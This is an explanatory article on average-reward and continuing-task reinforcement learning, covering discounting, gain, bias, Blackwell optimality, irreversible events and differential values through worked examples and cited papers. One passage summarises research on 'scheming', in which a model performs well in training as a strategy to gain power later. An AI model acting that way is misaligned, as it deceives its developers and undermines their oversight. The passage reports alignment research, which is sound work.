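# Average-Reward and Continuing-Task Reinforcement Learning: How Far Ahead Agents Look When Training Has No Episodes

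## Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, which changes and returns a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that its later actions bring more reward. Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots.

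Most of this work divides experience into episodes, which are stretches of interaction that end, after which the environment normally returns to a starting condition. The agent's score is the total reward it collected during the episode. A continuing task has no end and all later rewards count, so their total may not be finite. One common remedy is to score the agent on its average reward, the amount it receives per step in the long run. Removing the end point also changes how far into the future an agent's estimates reach.

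### A chess game and a stockroom

When a program plays chess, the *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts the board does not show, such as whether a king may still castle. An *action* is a legal move. The opponent is part of the environment, so one step consists of the program's move and the opponent's reply. The *policy* is the rule the program uses to pick its moves, and it usually gives each legal move a probability instead of naming a single one. A simple reward scheme gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every step before the game is over. Checkmate is a *termination*, a real end of the task. Setting up the pieces again afterwards is a *reset*, and the old position has no effect on the new game.

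The standard mathematical description of such a setup is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, so that earlier history adds nothing. This sounds like a strong assumption about the world, but it is largely a demand on the bookkeeping. As Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, one can always meet it by widening the state until it contains enough of the past. (That is why castling rights have to be part of the chess state.)

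The *return* from step $t$ is the reward that the agent collects from there on. If the game ends at step $T$, it is

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{T-1},$$

and in chess at most one term of this sum differs from zero. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Under the reward scheme above, a position with a value of 0.4 is one from which the program's chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by 40 percentage points. The value belongs to the position and the policy together: the same position can be worth 0.4 to a strong player and less than nothing to a weak one.

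A shop decides each evening how much to order. The state is the stock on the shelves and on its way from the supplier, the action is the size of the order, and the reward is the day's takings less the cost of buying and storing goods. The randomness comes from customers. All the definitions carry over except one, because there is no final step $T$. An order that is too large fills the shelves for weeks, and the stock never resets to a standard level at which past orders stop mattering. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) groups inventory management with content recommendation and portfolio management because in all three the designer does not control how the environment behaves, and so cannot reset it.

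In other cases the designer can choose whether the task ends. When a robot that is learning to walk falls over, the designer can end the episode and stop counting rewards. Alternatively, the designer can penalize the fall, have someone put the robot back on its feet, and keep counting rewards. Wan and colleagues observe that the second arrangement can lead to better performance overall, because the robot may risk falling for the sake of higher rewards later, whereas the first teaches it to avoid falling almost regardless of the rewards it gives up.

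Murphy writes "continual task" for what most authors call a continuing task. *Continual learning* is a separate concept, meaning learning that goes on during deployment and persists, whatever objective it serves. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that meets a stream of changing tasks and has to learn the new ones without forgetting the old, with limited memory and computation. The survey allows these tasks to be either episodic or continuing, so an agent could go on learning for years from short episodes alone.

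### Keeping the sum finite

Suppose one ordering policy earns the shop 100 a day and another earns 90. Any learning algorithm needs to determine which policy is better, but it cannot do so by comparing total earnings, because both totals are infinite over an unlimited future. There are three usual ways to solve this problem.

The simplest approach is to end the sum. Pan and colleagues define an episodic MDP by adding a horizon $H$, the largest number of steps in an episode, and summing the rewards up to that point without discounting. The rules of chess provide an end, but for the shop one would have to be invented, and it would distort behaviour close to it. If the score covers thirty days, goods that arrive too late to sell by day thirty only add cost, so the best policy lets the shelves run empty.

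A second repair is to discount. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the discount factor, shrinks a reward's weight for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

As long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite even if the interaction never stops. A constant reward of $r$ a step adds up to $r/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the two ordering policies score 10,000 and 9,000, and the first correctly ranks higher. But discounting also gives rewards less weight the further away they are. At the same discount factor, a reward 100 days away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward a year away for less than 3%.

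Murphy interprets discounting by $\gamma$ as assuming that the interaction stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The expected lifetime is then on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For a controller that acts every tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 gives an expected lifetime of about two seconds. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if the agent reaches it in 15 steps, and 0.84 if it takes 17. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the agent is completely myopic.

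The remaining fix is to use the average reward, which is the total divided by the number of steps, and take its limit as the number of steps grows. The shop's two policies then score 100 and 90, and every date has equal weight.

Authors disagree about which objective to use for continuing tasks. Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward when the interaction can go on forever, whereas Pan and colleagues include a discount factor in their definition of a continuing MDP. So calling a task continuing does not specify the agent's horizon. For example, a continuing task with $\gamma = 0.9$ has an effective horizon of about ten steps, which is shorter than many chess games.

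### Three ideas about learning

*Policy-gradient learning* directly adjusts the policy, typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that turns a state into probabilities for the actions. In REINFORCE, the oldest version, the agent plays a whole episode. The algorithm then computes the return $G_t$ that followed each action $a_t$ and shifts the parameters in the direction $G_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$. This makes an action more probable if a positive return followed and less probable if a negative one did, in proportion to the size of the return. After a won chess game, every move of that game becomes a little more likely, including the blunders, and it takes many games for the good moves to become more likely than the bad ones. To reduce this noise, practitioners subtract a baseline from the return, commonly the value of the state, so that an action gains probability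 only when things went better than expected. This form of the method needs a complete return, which a stockroom never provides because its operation has no end, unless somebody cuts the record off at an arbitrary point.

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, estimates the value function and does so one step at a time. Suppose that the current estimate for a chess position is 0.2. The program moves, the opponent replies, the reward is 0, and the estimate for the new position is 0.5. The old estimate now looks too low. The size of the discrepancy is the TD error,

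$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which comes to 0.3 here if $\gamma = 1$. The algorithm then moves the old estimate some fraction of the way, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the position goes from 0.2 to 0.23. Nothing in the rule refers to the end of the game, so with a discount factor below 1 it works for the stockroom as well. Q-learning, a close relative, keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, and the agent can act on these estimates by taking the action with the highest one.

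*Bootstrapping* means correcting one estimate using another, as TD learning does, without waiting for the outcome. In a worked example from Murphy's overview, an agent walks down a corridor of three cells and earns a reward of 1 for stepping out at the far end. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. After the first episode, only the last cell's estimate has changed, to 1. The middle cell's estimate becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the first cell's becomes 0.81 in the third. Each update used only one step of experience, but the first cell's estimate now reflects a reward three steps away. The amount of experience used in a single update therefore does not determine how far ahead an estimate reaches.

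Bootstrapping can make value estimates diverge when it is combined with approximate value functions (such as neural networks) and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In a standard counterexample with seven states, every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is zero, but the parameters of the estimate grow without limit.

Actor-critic methods combine a policy, called the actor, with a learned value function, called the critic, that is used to train it. In the simplest version, the TD error replaces the return in the policy-gradient update, so an action becomes more probable if the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state exceeds its estimate for the current state. The actor can therefore improve at every step, even if the task never ends. It learns about the distant future only through the critic's estimates.

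### A loop of three states

An environment with only three states, A, B and C, is enough to compare the different scores. It has no randomness and never terminates.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 1 |
| A | leave | B | 0 |
| B | (no choice) | C | 0 |
| C | (no choice) | A | 6 |

The agent has a choice only in A. An agent that always stays there earns 1 on every step, while one that always leaves goes round the loop and earns 0, 0, 6 repeatedly. An agent that leaves gives up a small reward now for a larger one on the third step.

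### Why the time span matters

How far ahead an agent looks also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the possibility that a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs, and calls this *scheming*. On his account, a scheming model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, have goals that concern what happens after the episode, and treat good performance now as a way to gain power that would serve those goals. Carlsmith defines the episode as the span over which training actually pushes the model to optimize, which may differ from the unit that developers call an episode. Training works against a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within that span. He thinks goals that reach past the span are more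 likely in models that developers train for long-term objectives. Researchers disagree about what form a goal would take inside a network. Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, treats the critic's estimates as the system's values, and the essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* likewise looks for an AI's values in the function that its critic implements. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue instead that talk of goals is a way of summarizing behaviour, and that an objective inside a system may have little to do with what the system ends up doing. If the critic's estimates are the system's values, the horizon of the value function is close to the horizon of a goal, whereas on Belrose and Pope's view it is one of several influences on behaviour.

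Two questions remain. The first is how far into the future a value function reaches when the task never ends, compared with one learned from episodes or under a discount. The second is whether letting frontier systems, the most capable current models, keep learning after release would introduce objectives without an end, or whether that learning would still come in episodes.

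## The average-reward objective and what it ignores

A policy's average reward, or *gain*, is its expected total reward over $N$ steps divided by $N$, in the limit as $N$ grows:

$$g_\pi(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

In the loop of three states, always staying in A has a gain of 1 and always leaving has a gain of 2, so leaving is the better policy. An agent with only two steps left should stay, because staying earns 2 and leaving earns 0. With three steps left, it should leave, because leaving earns 6 and staying earns 3. A discounted agent's choice depends on its discount factor $\gamma$. From A, staying forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and leaving every time is worth $6\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^3)$, so leaving is worth more when $5\gamma^2-\gamma-1>0$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.558.

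The limit does not always exist. Suppose an agent stays in A for about 10 steps, goes round the loop for about 100, stays in A for 1,000, and so on, with each stretch ten times as long as the last. Its average reward keeps swinging between about 1.1 and 1.9. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) considers finite environments and policies that do not change over time, for which the limit always exists.

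One can also compute the gain from the fraction of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the agent spends in each state:

$$g_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s),$$

where $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward for a step taken from $s$. An agent that goes round the loop spends a third of its time in each state, which gives $(0+0+6)/3 = 2$.

### When the starting state matters

Under a fixed policy, some states are *transient*, meaning that after some point the agent never returns to them. The others form *recurrent classes*, groups of states that the agent keeps revisiting and never leaves. Rewards in transient states have no effect on the gain.

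An environment is *unichain* if every fixed policy produces exactly one recurrent class. The three-state loop is unichain because the class is A alone if the agent always stays in A, and all three states if it sometimes leaves. Under any fixed policy, the agent ends up in the same class wherever it starts, so the policy has the same gain from every starting state.

If the agent can also wait in C for a reward of 0, the environment becomes *multichain*, because a policy that stays in A and waits in C has two recurrent classes. That policy has a gain of 1 from A and 0 from B or C. The best achievable gain is still 2 from every state, because an agent in C can always go back to A. The environment is also *weakly communicating*, which means that for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other, except for states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.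 In every weakly communicating environment, the best gain is the same from all starting states, even if particular policies do worse from some of them.

The final change adds a trapdoor in A that drops the agent into a new state D, where it earns 1.5 a step and cannot get out. The best gain is now 2 from A, B or C and 1.5 from D. According to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026), a better policy can always steer an agent out of a bad region it entered by mistake if the environment is weakly communicating, but in an environment with trapdoors the agent may be stuck there permanently.

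A learner usually does not know in advance which class its environment belongs to, and average-reward methods have to assume one. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, faced this problem when training agents to satisfy rules written in a formal language. To track progress on a rule, they attach an automaton to the environment, a small machine that records what has happened so far. Even if the agent can reach every state of the original environment from every other, adding the automaton may create states it cannot return to after leaving, and the usual convergence guarantees then no longer hold. They had to design the automaton's rewards and transitions to avoid this.

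### A million wasted steps

Suppose the agent stays in A for a million steps and then starts going round the loop. After $N$ total steps, its average reward is about $2 - 1{,}000{,}000/N$. This is 1.999 after a billion steps and exactly 2 in the limit, so the agent has the same gain as one that left at once, even though it loses a million units of reward by waiting. The same holds for any finite delay, however long or bad, provided the agent can still reach the loop afterwards.

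Chess is an extreme case. A game becomes an endless process if we add a final state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy in such a model has a gain of 0, so a grandmaster's policy has the same gain as a beginner's.

Yu and Heidt found the same weakness in their own learning algorithm. In one of their examples, the agent must reach an exit that leads to a state with a gain of 1. The direct route gives a reward of $-K$, while a detour one step longer gives 2. Both routes have the same gain, so the algorithm may settle on the direct one and forgo $K+2$ in reward, which can be arbitrarily large.

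For some goals this indifference is an advantage. Kazemi and colleagues work with *absolute liveness* requirements, such as "keep returning to the charging station forever", which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. An average over an endless future suits such a goal because an agent that fails to charge for a week and then returns regularly has still met the requirement in full. A rule such as "never enter this room" is different because a single visit breaks it permanently.

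Any permanent improvement in the average also outweighs any temporary loss. An agent on the loop would raise its gain by giving up a million steps of reward for an extra 0.001 per step from then on, even though it would take two billion steps to earn the loss back.

### Criteria that break the ties

Mathematicians have refined the gain in several ways so that early rewards count when policies have equal averages. *Bias optimality* uses the bias, or differential value, which is the expected sum of all later rewards after subtracting the gain from each. (Where the running sum oscillates, as it does on the loop, the bias is its average.) Each step of staying in A earns 1, which is 1 less than the gain, so an agent that stays for a million steps has a bias 1,000,000 lower than one that leaves at once. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias from every state among the policies with the highest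 gain.

*Overtaking optimality* compares running totals directly. Write $R_N(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ after $N$ steps. A policy $\pi^*$ is overtaking optimal if, for every rival $\pi$,

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\,\big[R_N(\pi^*) - R_N(\pi)\big] \ge 0,$$

so that in the long run it is never behind. Leaving at once passes this test against the million-step delay, since it builds up a lead of about a million and keeps it. But some environments have no overtaking-optimal policy. Suppose the agent must choose once between a stream of rewards that pays 1 at every step and a stream that pays 0, 3, 0 over and over. The totals after one, two and three steps are 1, 2, 3 for the steady stream and 0, 3, 3 for the uneven one. The pattern then repeats, so the lead changes hands forever. Bias optimality does not help either, because the two streams have the same gain and the same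 bias.

*Blackwell optimality* settles this case. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some critical discount factor $\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}} < 1$, it is optimal from every state at every discount factor in $[\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}, 1)$. The uneven stream's discounted value is lower than the steady stream's by $(1-\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma^3)$, which is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1, so the steady stream is better by this criterion.

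An expansion of the discounted value for $\gamma$ close to 1 connects the gain, the bias and Blackwell optimality:

$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + e(\gamma),$$

where $h$ is the bias and the remainder $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On the loop, leaving from A has a gain of 2 and a bias of −2, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the first two terms give 198, and the exact value is 197.99. The gain dominates when $\gamma$ is near 1, the bias breaks ties in the gain, and further terms inside $e(\gamma)$ break ties in the bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a family of criteria, due to Veinott (1969), that takes these terms in order and arrives at Blackwell optimality after finitely many of them.

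Every finite environment has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which also has the highest possible gain, so optimizing with a discount factor above some critical value below 1 yields an average-optimal policy. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) derived a general upper bound on this critical value that doesn't require the environment to be unichain or weakly communicating.

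How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on how long actions take to produce rewards. The threshold on the three-state loop is 0.558. If the loop has 30 states and gives a reward of 60 at the end, leaving still averages 2 a step, but the threshold rises to about 0.958. With 300 states and a reward of 600, it is about 0.996. A discounted agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would therefore choose correctly on the 30-state loop but wrongly on the 300-state loop.

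### The argument against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting is unsuited to continuing tasks when the agent uses function approximation, such as a neural network. An optimization problem needs a set of candidates and a single number that scores each one. The usual definition of discounted optimality provides no such number, only the requirement that an optimal policy's discounted value be at least as high as any other policy's in *every* state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. But a network of limited size cannot represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one may be better than another in some states and worse in others.

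Consider two states, X and Y, that alternate whatever the agent does. The network cannot tell them apart, so it has to act alike in both. Pressing the left button pays 3 in X and 0 in Y, and pressing the right button pays 0 in X and 2 in Y. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the values are:

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

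Neither policy is better from both states. Pressing the buttons at random does not resolve this, because a higher probability of pressing left raises the value of X but lowers the value of Y. The average reward ranks the policies clearly.

An obvious remedy is to take a weighted average of the states' values. If the weights are the probabilities of starting in each state, an agent that starts in Y should press right forever, even though it would earn less over any long period. Naik and colleagues reject these weights because they give too much importance to the start of a task that never ends, and because the agent may never see its starting states again.

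The weights could instead be the fractions of time that the agent spends in each state. In that case the discount factor stops mattering:

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\gamma_\pi(s) = \frac{g_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent's state follows the distribution $d_\pi$ now, it follows the same distribution at every later step. The expected reward is therefore $g_\pi$ at each step, and the expected discounted sum is $g_\pi(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = g_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. For the policy that always presses left, the weighted value is $(4+2)/2 = 3$, which equals $1.5/(1-0.5)$. Maximizing the weighted value is the same as maximizing the average reward, whatever the discount factor.

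Ordinary discounted algorithms can still fail to maximize the average reward, because the weights $d_\pi$ in the identity change with the policy. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain this and derive the identity line by line in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*. In the three-state loop at $\gamma = 0.5$, staying is worth 2 from A, 3.5 from B and 7 from C, while leaving is worth 1.71, 3.43 and 6.86, so staying is better from every state. But an agent that stays spends all its time in A, so its weighted value is 2, whereas an agent that leaves divides its time equally among the three states and has a weighted value of 4. Q-learning compares actions one state at a time, so at this discount factor it would learn to stay.

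Naik and colleagues do not think raising $\gamma$ towards 1 solves the problem in practice. The critical value of $\gamma$ depends on features of the environment that the learner does not know, and most discounted algorithms become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Kazemi and colleagues repeat both points and rely on the 2019 argument to explain why they chose the average reward.

The title of the 2019 paper by Naik and colleagues overstates its argument. The discounted value from the starting distribution is a well-defined objective, and Dewanto and Gallagher write it down as the one that discounted policy-gradient methods maximize. Naik and colleagues object to its relevance, so the disagreement is about whether the start deserves special weight. For a system that runs indefinitely, a score that always depends on the first few states is hard to defend. However, the average reward gives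 the start no weight at all, which is also hard to defend when early rewards matter, as they do for a shop that has to survive its first year.

### What the discount factor is good for

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish two uses of discounting. Sometimes the discount factor describes the problem itself, as when money earns interest or a machine has a fixed chance of breaking down at every step regardless of what the agent does. In other cases, the designer adds it as part of the solution method, to keep the sum of rewards finite. The average reward is an alternative only to this second, artificial use.

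One advantage of artificial discounting is that its theory holds for every class of environment, including those with trapdoors. Discounting also makes learning converge. Each round of exact value updates shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates lead to a single answer from any starting point. Without discounting, this guarantee disappears, and the estimates on the loop would grow without limit. A lower discount factor also reduces the noise in policy-gradient estimates but adds a systematic error.

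The drawback of discounting is that someone has to choose $\gamma$. In a Q-learning experiment on a grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83. Higher values slowed learning, and lower ones produced worse policies. The critical value also shifted with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among environments of the same type. Where rewards are rare, however, a discount factor below the critical value can improve results, because it reduces the errors in the value estimates by more than it distorts the objective.

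On balance they favour the average reward, and their case is strongest for environments in which the agent revisits every state under every policy. There the gain takes all states into account, a gain-optimal policy is automatically Blackwell optimal, and there is no $\gamma$ to tune. In environments with transient states, they treat optimising the gain as a first step, followed by the bias and the finer criteria.

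### Events that cannot be undone

All these refinements concern rewards before the agent settles down. Irreversible events raise a different difficulty because they determine where it settles. Yu and Heidt give the examples of a robot descending a slope too steep to climb again and one damaging its own parts on a risky route. Permanent shutdown is another example. Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

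In such an environment, the recurrent class the agent ends up in may depend on chance, and a policy's gain is then the average of the classes' gains, weighted by the probability of ending in each. Yu and Heidt's algorithm uses this by dividing the environment into regions within which the agent can move freely and learning the best gain available in each. It then solves a simplified problem to choose whether the agent should stay in or leave each region. The only reward in this problem is the gain of the region where the agent finally stops.

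Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and stays forever in whichever region it enters. The first door leads to a region that gives a reward of 4 per step. The second leads with equal probability to a region that gives 10 per step or to one that gives nothing. The gain is 4 for the first door and 5 for the second, so the criterion selects the second. But no agent that takes the second door averages 5 in the long run, because each receives either 10 per step or nothing.

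Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* on this gap. They call a reward process *ergodic* if the average over time in a single run equals the average across many runs at a single moment. They prove that the two averages agree in the long run if the process has one recurrent class and does not move through it in a fixed cycle. The averages can differ if the process has several recurrent classes or a state it cannot leave.

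The paper's opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 for each delivery and loses 1 per step. The direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% risk on each trip that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The expected reward per trip is about 89 for the direct route and 80 for the safe one, so maximizing it favors the direct route, even though a robot that always goes that way will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. The long-run average correctly favors the safe route, which has a gain of $80/20 = 4$. The direct route has a gain of 0 because the robot earns nothing after it is destroyed.

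If the robot had to take the same 1% risk only once to reach a district that yields a reward of 4.1 per step, the gain would rise from 4 to about 4.06, and crossing would be the better choice under this criterion. But a one-in-a-million risk repeated on every trip would reduce the gain to 0, however many deliveries the robot made first.

The gain still contains an expected value, so averaging over time does not remove the underlying problem. Baumann and colleagues show this with a betting game. An agent starts with 100 and stakes a fraction of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. If it stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, to about 13,000 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so an agent with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.50 left. Simulated agents that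 staked everything ended close to zero, and agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, also lost money.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that average-reward learning would fail here as well, because taking the expectation first makes $\alpha = 1$ look best. Strictly speaking, the game doesn't meet the conditions for a well-defined gain, because the rewards grow with wealth and the expected average is infinite for every positive $\alpha$. To do well in its own single run, an agent should maximize its typical growth rate, which means staking a quarter of its wealth and gaining about 0.6% a round. Baumann and colleagues review remedies designed to maximize this growth rate, for example by training on transformed returns. These work on the coin game, but researchers have so far tried them only in simple environments.

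Irreversible events also limit what an agent can learn. Yu and Heidt's method requires advance knowledge of which states can follow which, and it may need data from several separate runs, because one run may not visit every region that matters. If an agent has only one uninterrupted run and falls through the trapdoor into D, it collects no further experience of A, B or C.

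## How far ahead a differential value function looks

The gain is a single number for a whole policy. An agent that always leaves A has a gain of 2 wherever it starts on the three-state loop, so the gain doesn't show whether C is a better state to be in than B. Kim, Cho and Laber (2025) point out in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* that the average reward gives no information about how desirable individual states are. The differential value, or bias, provides that information, which an agent needs when it picks one action at a time because its actions determine which states come next.

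### Rewards measured against the average

The *differential return* from step $t$ is the sum whose expectation from state $s$ is the differential value $h_\pi(s)$:

$$G_t = (r_t - g) + (r_{t+1} - g) + (r_{t+2} - g) + \dots$$

A step that pays exactly the gain adds nothing to this sum, however far off that step is.

An agent that goes round the loop from C earns 6, 0, 0 repeatedly, which becomes 4, −2, −2 after subtracting the gain. The running total then cycles through 4, 2, 0 without converging. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) averages the running totals, which gives 2 for C. The totals from B are −2, 2, 0, which average 0, and those from A are −2, −4, 0, which average −2.

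Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) observe in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* that the expected total reward after $N$ steps stays close to the line $g_\pi N + h_\pi(s)$, whose slope is the gain and whose intercept is the differential value. The lines for starting states A and C both rise by 2 per step, but the line for C is always 4 higher. In a chess game that ends in a permanent state with zero reward, the slope is 0 and the intercept is the expected return of the game. A position with an ordinary episodic value of 0.4 therefore also has a differential value of 0.4.

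Taking the first reward out of the sum leaves the differential return from the next step, so $G_t = r_t - g + G_{t+1}$. Averaging over the policy's actions and the states that may follow gives

$$h_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) - g_\pi + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h_\pi(s')\Big].$$

This is a *Bellman equation*, the general name for an equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The discounted version has no $g_\pi$ and multiplies the last term by $\gamma$. On the loop, the equation becomes

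$$h(A) = 0 - 2 + h(B), \qquad h(B) = 0 - 2 + h(C), \qquad h(C) = 6 - 2 + h(A),$$

and the values −2, 0 and 2 satisfy all three lines.

The same expression can evaluate a single departure from the policy. If the agent stays in A once and then resumes the loop, the value is $1 - 2 + h(A) = -3$, which is 1 less than the −2 for leaving at once. The value is lower because the agent earns 1 on a step when it averages 2 per step, and it ends up back in A. If no action in any state beats the policy's own choice by this measure, no other policy has a higher gain.

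### Why the values have no fixed zero

The three equations for the loop contain four unknowns, the gain and the three values. Adding the equations cancels the values and leaves $3g = 6$, so the gain must be 2. (With a gain of 1.9, the value of A would have to exceed itself by 0.3.) The values are not unique. Both 0, 2, 4 and −2, 0, 2 satisfy the equations, and adding any constant to all three values gives another solution, because the constant appears once on each side of every equation and cancels. In a discounted Bellman equation, the constant would be multiplied by $\gamma$ on the right-hand side but not on the left, so discounted values can't be shifted this way.

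Setting the value of some reference state to 0 removes the ambiguity. Defining the values as sums of differences from the gain also removes it, by making their average 0 when each state is weighted by the time the agent spends there, as with −2, 0 and 2. Dewanto and colleagues compare differential values to potential energy in physics, where the zero level is also arbitrary and only differences matter.

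The choice of action depends only on differences in value, so the missing constant does not affect it. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) tested this idea with a critic that takes two states and estimates how much more one is worth than the other, without estimating the value of either state alone. Combined with PPO, it performed competitively with standard PPO on 49 Atari games. These experiments used discounted rewards, so the absolute level of the values was not needed in the discounted setting either.

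### What a discounted value contains

The expansion that links discounted values to the gain and the bias comes from splitting each reward into the gain and its difference from the gain:

$$V_\gamma(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t] - g\big) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + \underbrace{h(s) + e(s,\gamma)}_{\text{centered value}}.$$

The first part is the same for every state. The second part, the centered value, is a discounted differential return. The remainder $e(s,\gamma)$ is the change caused by discounting.

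The figures for the loop under the policy of always leaving A are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 7.87 | 9.84 | 12.30 |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 17.93 | 19.93 | 22.14 |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 197.99 | 199.99 | 202.01 |
| Centered value, $\gamma = 0.8$ | −2.13 | −0.16 | 2.30 |
| Centered value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | −2.07 | −0.07 | 2.14 |
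| Centered value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | −2.01 | −0.01 | 2.01 |
| Differential value | −2 | 0 | 2 |

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop, with a reward of 3 instead of 6, to show that discounted values grow enormously as $\gamma$ rises while centered values barely change. With the reward of 6 used here, the constant is 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the differences that matter for choosing actions are at most about 4. An algorithm that learns discounted values has to estimate the 200 accurately in every state before it can reliably estimate those differences.

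The remainder shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-\gamma$. For C it is 0.14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.013 at $\gamma = 0.99$. According to *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it reflects both how much reward the agent collects and how many steps pass before it does. Timing therefore still affects how actions compare when $\gamma$ is below 1. Staying in A once loses 1 in differential value and 0.98 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but gains 0.14 at $\gamma = 0.5$, which is below the loop's threshold.

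### A machine that runs or stands still

A discount factor of 0.99 makes almost no difference on the loop, since an agent never waits more than three steps for a reward. In a second example, there are only two states, but consequences can last for any length of time. A machine gives a reward of 1 on each step it is running and 0 on each step it is stopped. After every step it switches to the other state with probability $p$. For now the agent has no choices, and the only question is how much better it is to start with the machine running than stopped.

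The gain is 1/2 for any $p$ above 0, because the machine runs half the time in the long run. To find the advantage of starting with it running, compare two copies of the machine, one running and one stopped. On the first step the running copy earns 1 more. One step later it is running with probability $1-p$, and the other copy is running with probability $p$, so the expected difference is $1-2p$. Each further step multiplies the difference by $1-2p$ again. The total advantage is

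$$h(\text{running}) - h(\text{stopped}) = 1 + (1-2p) + (1-2p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{2p}.$$

Discounting multiplies the term $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, so the sum becomes $1/(1-\gamma(1-2p))$. An episode of 100 steps keeps only the first 100 terms.

| Switching probability $p$ | Average reward | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
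| 0.01 | 50 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 83.5 | 90.7 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

At $p = 0.5$ the machine's next state does not depend on its present one, so starting with it running brings one extra unit of reward and nothing afterwards. All three methods therefore give the same answer, even though one of them counts rewards forever. At $p = 0.001$, starting with the machine running continues to bring extra reward for many hundreds of steps, and the discounted and episodic values leave out more than four fifths of it.

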